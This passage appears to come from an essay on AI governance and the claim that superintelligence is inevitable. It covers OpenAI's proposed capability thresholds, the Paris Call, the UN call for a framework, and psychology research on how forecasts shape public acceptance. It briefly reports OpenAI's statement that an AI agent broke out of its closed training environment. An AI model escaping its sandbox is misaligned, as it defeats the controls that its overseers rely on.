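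Constantin (2026) reports for The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score derived from pretraining loss. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, had suggested this a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

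AI companies sometimes admit that they could stop. In 2015 Altman wrote that preventing the development of AI was almost certainly impossible, but he later named never building superintelligence as an acceptable outcome. Constantin also reports OpenAI's statement that an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment in September, and that the company then paused work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". If so, the company still had some choice despite competition.

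The critics can find support in the same announcement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for "deliberate choices", but they also write that "it is imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their pledge compares never building superintelligence with losing control of it, but they aim to build it and keep control. The pledge would therefore stop them only if somebody decided the safeguards were inadequate. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

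In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That was accurate on the day the proposal appeared, since no company had any new obligations. It is a little unfair to an opening proposal, though, because negotiations have to start somewhere.

OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. A developer that blames competition for the race should want rules that bind everyone, but such rules need inspections and penalties, and OpenAI's announcement includes neither. The announcement partly meets Barkett's demand that companies appear as commercial actors, because Altman and Brockman discuss AI from a "commercial" perspective as well as a national and a human one. When they discuss the commercial perspective, they praise competition in general.

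Governments had made their own attempt three weeks earlier. France published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, backed by six countries and ten companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories. The signatories promised ways to shut systems down, alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the agreement had no means of enforcement.

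The opening of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), whose text the Dutch government published, supports part of O'Sullivan's complaint. The signatories describe a shared interest in building advanced AI and an ambition to lay the foundations for its "safe adoption". They do not ask whether to build the most advanced systems. But they also say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is an argument for acting together rather than giving up. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), President Macron said that participants in talks in Paris had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts and accountability for developers. All three measures would help a government that wanted to stop a dangerous project, but none would require a government to stop one.

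On 23 November, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He can propose such a framework, but only governments can agree to it. The table compares the three initiatives with the treaty that has helped limit the number of nuclear powers.

| Initiative | Limit | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
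|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposal | Companies have yet to agree on one | Not named | Not named |
| Paris Call | No common limit | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | None in law, since it is a voluntary declaration |
| Guterres's call | Governments have yet to write one | Independent overseers, who do not yet exist | Governments have yet to decide |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Members without nuclear weapons may not acquire them | International inspectors | Referral to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |

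A statement of willingness can still matter without enforcement. In the first game described earlier, each developer holds back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A sincere promise that raises this estimate from 50 to 70 per cent is enough to prevent a race. In the second game, where a lone racer gains more than it would from mutual restraint, the same promise changes nothing, and only a penalty can help. Companies that are sure they are playing the first game have little to lose by accepting penalties, since they do not intend to break the agreement.

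The AI Act already gives the European Commission some binding powers over AI companies. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and can order a model withdrawn from the European market. But the Act governs what companies may offer to Europeans. It does not prohibit anyone from training a superintelligence, and a company that kept one for its own use in another country might never be subject to it.

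Voluntary declarations have sometimes led to binding limits. In 1985 governments signed an ozone-layer convention that committed them to research and cooperation but did not restrict any chemicals. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons and to impose trade restrictions on countries that did not join.

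## Does the public become passive when told the future is fixed?

Governments are more likely to turn a voluntary declaration into a binding treaty if voters press them to. Many critics fear that talk of inevitability discourages voters from pressing for one. Untangled's *The Inevitability Machine*, for example, warns of stories that "decide which futures we still bother to imagine". The critics' claim is about psychology, so researchers can test it.

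Someone who hears that superintelligence is certain might come to like the idea. She might still dislike it but stop signing petitions because she thinks they are useless. Or she might resent having no say and fight harder. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people come to like what they expect, while the critics are more worried that people will give up.

### Sour grapes and sweet lemons

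*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university campus in California in the week before the US presidential election of November 2000. Each questionnaire opened with one of five forecasts attributed to experts, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

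Republicans and Democrats both rated Gore higher when the forecast favoured him. Republicans did the same with Bush. Democrats also seemed to rate Bush higher as his chances improved, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party did not change their ratings. Psychologists call the partisans' shift rationalisation, which means adjusting one's preferences to fit what one expects or cannot change.

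In a second study, 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Students disliked a large increase less when it seemed more likely, and wanted a large cut less when it seemed less likely. The probability of a small change did not affect their attitudes, so people apparently rationalise only when they have something at stake.

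Both studies measured reactions to outcomes that were expected but had not yet happened. But Kay and colleagues never described an outcome as inevitable. The highest probability they gave the students was 80 per cent, and people in the election survey could still vote. If the finding applies to superintelligence, even a careful conditional forecast might make worried people dislike the prospect a little less.

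### Certain, or only very likely

*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) came closer to testing inevitability. In the study, 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. Another also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

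Compared with students who had not read about a new law, those who thought the lower speed limits were certain to take effect viewed them more favourably, and those who thought they were only likely to take effect viewed them less favourably. Students who drove often accounted for both effects.

The second experiment, with 258 American residents, asked about a ban on using a phone while driving. People who read that the ban was certain said using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who read that officials might still vote the ban down said it mattered more, and the effect was about the same whether the chance of defeat was "quite small" or "reasonable". Americans who read about the same ban in India showed neither reaction, which suggests that participants were not simply inferring from the government's decision whether a ban was a good idea.

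People accepted a law when it was certain, but a slim chance of escaping it was enough to make them defiant. Inevitability claims and conditional forecasts differ in a similar way. However, the laws were certain because a government had chosen them, and a later government could repeal them. They were also fairly minor. Laurin and colleagues suspected that people would not rationalise something abhorrent even if it were certain, such as a law under which the state arranged all marriages. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone might not rationalise that either.

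The 2002 and 2012 papers are hard to reconcile, although Kay worked on both. In the first, people viewed unwelcome outcomes more favorably as they became more probable, but in the second, they resisted a restriction that was very likely. This may be because a ban takes away a freedom and a rise in fees does not. A campaigner against superintelligence would draw opposite lessons from the two papers. Going by the first, she should avoid calling it likely, whereas the second implies she could call it very likely as long as she insisted that people could still stop it.

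### When the change takes effect

In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin studied what happens when a change that people already expect becomes a fact. She ran three field studies, whose sample sizes and dates Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives:

- *Plastic water bottles.* San Francisco restricted their sale in 2014. Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban took effect and 50 others the following week. The second group viewed the ban more favourably.
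- *Smoking.* Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in 2015. Smokers had earlier estimated how much of their smoking they did in such places. Laurin surveyed 127 of them again two days before the law took effect, and their estimates had not changed. Another 121 answered two days after it took effect, and they now recalled having smoked less in the places it covered.
- *Donald Trump's first inauguration.* Laurin surveyed 621 Americans in early December 2016, in mid-January, and in the three days after the ceremony. After it, participants were nearly twice as likely to have become more favourable to Trump as to have become less so. Even people who had preferred another candidate tended to shift in his favour.

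These studies are about how people respond once a change has taken effect. Nearly everyone affected must have expected each change by the day before, so the main difference overnight was that it had happened. Laurin told the Association for Psychological Science, in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, that polls about a proposed policy will therefore overestimate opposition to it once it is in force.

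If this applies to superintelligence, people might accept it more readily once it exists. This is weak evidence about whether a forecast weakens their opposition beforehand, when they could still prevent superintelligence. Two of the three changes were bans. If the effect is general, a ban on superintelligence should become more popular soon after it comes into force, so rationalisation could help preserve restraint as well as undermine it.

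Some related findings have failed to replicate. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Kakimoto and colleagues tried in 2026 to reproduce a 2005 study by Kay and others and found none of the predicted effects in two experiments in Japan. In *When replication fails*, Sleegers (2024) argued that a failure to reproduce a major experiment on cognitive dissonance, one of the theories behind this research, did not disprove the theory. Neither replication repeated the studies described above, but several of those had small samples, so the true effects may be smaller than published.

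### Forecasts about AI

In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang describe an experiment that tested how 2,440 American adults respond to forecasts about AI. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060 respectively, and a fourth read no forecast. The survey took place in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), and the forecasts mentioned jobs from software engineering to nursing.

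An earlier forecast date generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, nor did it increase their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the group that did not, but had similar policy preferences. Only the 2060 date clearly raised worry by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable.

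Menon and Zhang varied the date of the job losses, not whether anyone could prevent them, so their experiment does not test the effect of calling the losses inevitable. Their comparison with the fourth group still bears somewhat on passivity. If hearing that AI will take jobs were enough to make people give up, support for limiting automation should have fallen, but the experiment detected no fall.

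Stories about job losses may simply be a poor way to change opinions about policy. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) likewise found that an account of automation did not increase Americans' support for government intervention. Ladreit attributed this to people's ideas about fairness and to how vulnerable they felt.

Other information does change what people want governments to do. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that Americans who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support stopping AI development and use completely. Even without that information, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats supported a ban. Opinions about AI policy can therefore change, and talk of inevitability might affect them too.

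In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues compared two descriptions of AI in a nationally representative survey. Respondents who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than those who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Like the genie in the Senate hearings, Pandora's box implies that what has been released cannot be put back. But it also implies that what has been released is harmful, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of irreversibility from that of danger.

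### Resigned people who want rules

Some people are resigned to AI. For *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed 13 people from fields such as finance, technology and public administration. Many felt powerless and regarded AI's rise as inevitable, and one asked, "Why expend the effort?"

Interview participants also answered a questionnaire on arrival, again after reading a story about an AI disaster (a discriminatory algorithm, a leak of personal data or a blackout), and a third time after reading a related newspaper headline. Their average agreement that AI companies need stricter regulation was 8.25 out of 10 on arrival, 9.42 after the story and 9.33 after the headline.

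The study had no control group, and Meier and colleagues deliberately chose frightening stories, so the increase proves little. The averages also appear to come from only twelve people, since thirteen whole-number answers cannot average 8.25. The starting figure is more interesting than the increase, because a group in which resignation was common already strongly favoured regulation.

People can consistently feel powerless as individuals and support collective action. A driver stuck on a bridge every morning can't do anything about the traffic by herself, which gives her a good reason to vote for a toll. Feeling powerless would make her passive only if she thought the council was powerless too.

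An institute at King's College London found a similar mixture in its report on resistance to AI in Britain. The institute's director, Devlin (2026), writes in *Down with AI doom* that 70 per cent of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. One respondent noted the "vast difference" between no longer using AI and no longer being exposed to it.

Devlin thinks powerlessness is feeding resentment of large technology companies, and mentions copyright lawsuits, marches against data centres and tens of thousands of people writing to their MPs. But Devlin wants people to resist, and the protesters may not be the people who feel powerless. It is also much harder for one person to avoid AI that is already in her phone and workplace than for governments to ban a machine nobody has built.

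### Polls and ballots

Americans have not become happier with the pace of AI development as AI has spread. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reported that in 2023, 49 per cent thought AI development was too fast and 2.5 per cent thought it was too slow. Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

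*Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a researcher's self-funded daily survey of 11 Americans. On average, support for further development fell. This makes it harder to extend Laurin's findings to AI, since people were growing less favourable to a technology that was already part of their lives. One possible reason is that AI keeps changing, so people never have a settled situation to get used to.

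The agreement between the parties is consistent with the observation by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. They ran a survey experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why. A lack of party conflict can look like apathy even when most voters want the same change.

Voting takes more effort than telling a pollster that AI is developing too fast. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B reported that opponents were concerned about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

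These results are strong evidence that years of hearing about an unstoppable technology have not made Americans unwilling to obstruct it. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence. Measures reach the ballot mostly where opponents have already organised, and someone who votes against a data centre to protect her water supply may have no objection to what it computes. A town can also refuse a data centre and see that nobody builds it there, but the company can look for another town, and voters have no comparable way to prevent superintelligence.

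The polls and ballots also do not show whether opposition would have been even stronger if nobody had called AI unstoppable. Only a comparison between people who hear that claim and people who do not could settle this.

### The missing experiment

A brief search found no experiment in which some people read that AI was inevitable and others did not. The closest work on fatalism comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues. Its *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to distinguish AI from human thinking because this "reduces fatalism and fear". According to the methods supplement to the institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), its survey experiments with 7,867 adults in 2022 and 2023 tested explanations of AI and its biases, not claims about whether anyone could stop AI.

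A suitable experiment would give three groups the same forecast, such as a 95 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2045 under present policy, with the same account of its dangers. One group would also read that no treaty could prevent superintelligence, another that a treaty could, and the third nothing about treaties. Without the third group, researchers could not tell whether talk of inevitability discourages people or talk of treaties encourages them. Researchers could quote real experts for both claims, because some experts hold each view.

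Participants would rate how good or bad superintelligence would be and how likely a ban would be to work. They would then have the chance to send their legislator a message asking for restrictions. Compared with people who read that a treaty could work, those who read that none could might respond in several ways:

| Response | Rating of superintelligence | Belief that a ban could work | Messages sent |
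|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | Higher | Lower | Fewer |
| Resignation | Same | Lower | Fewer |
| Defiance | Lower | Lower or the same | More |
| Disbelief in the claim | Same | Same | Same |

The question about bans matters because people do not automatically believe what they read in a questionnaire. When Kay and colleagues checked their tuition study on a separate group of students, raising the stated probability from 20 to 50 per cent increased the perceived likelihood only from about 4.3 to 4.6 on a nine-point scale. An experiment on AI might likewise find no effect simply because participants did not believe the claim.

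The study would also need to be large. Suppose that 10 per cent of people send a message after reading that a treaty could work, and 7 per cent after reading that none could. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 1,350 people in each group, more than twice as many as Menon and Zhang had. They should also contact participants again some weeks later, because the effect of reading a single paragraph may wear off quickly, while an official or an engineer may hear every week that AI is unstoppable.
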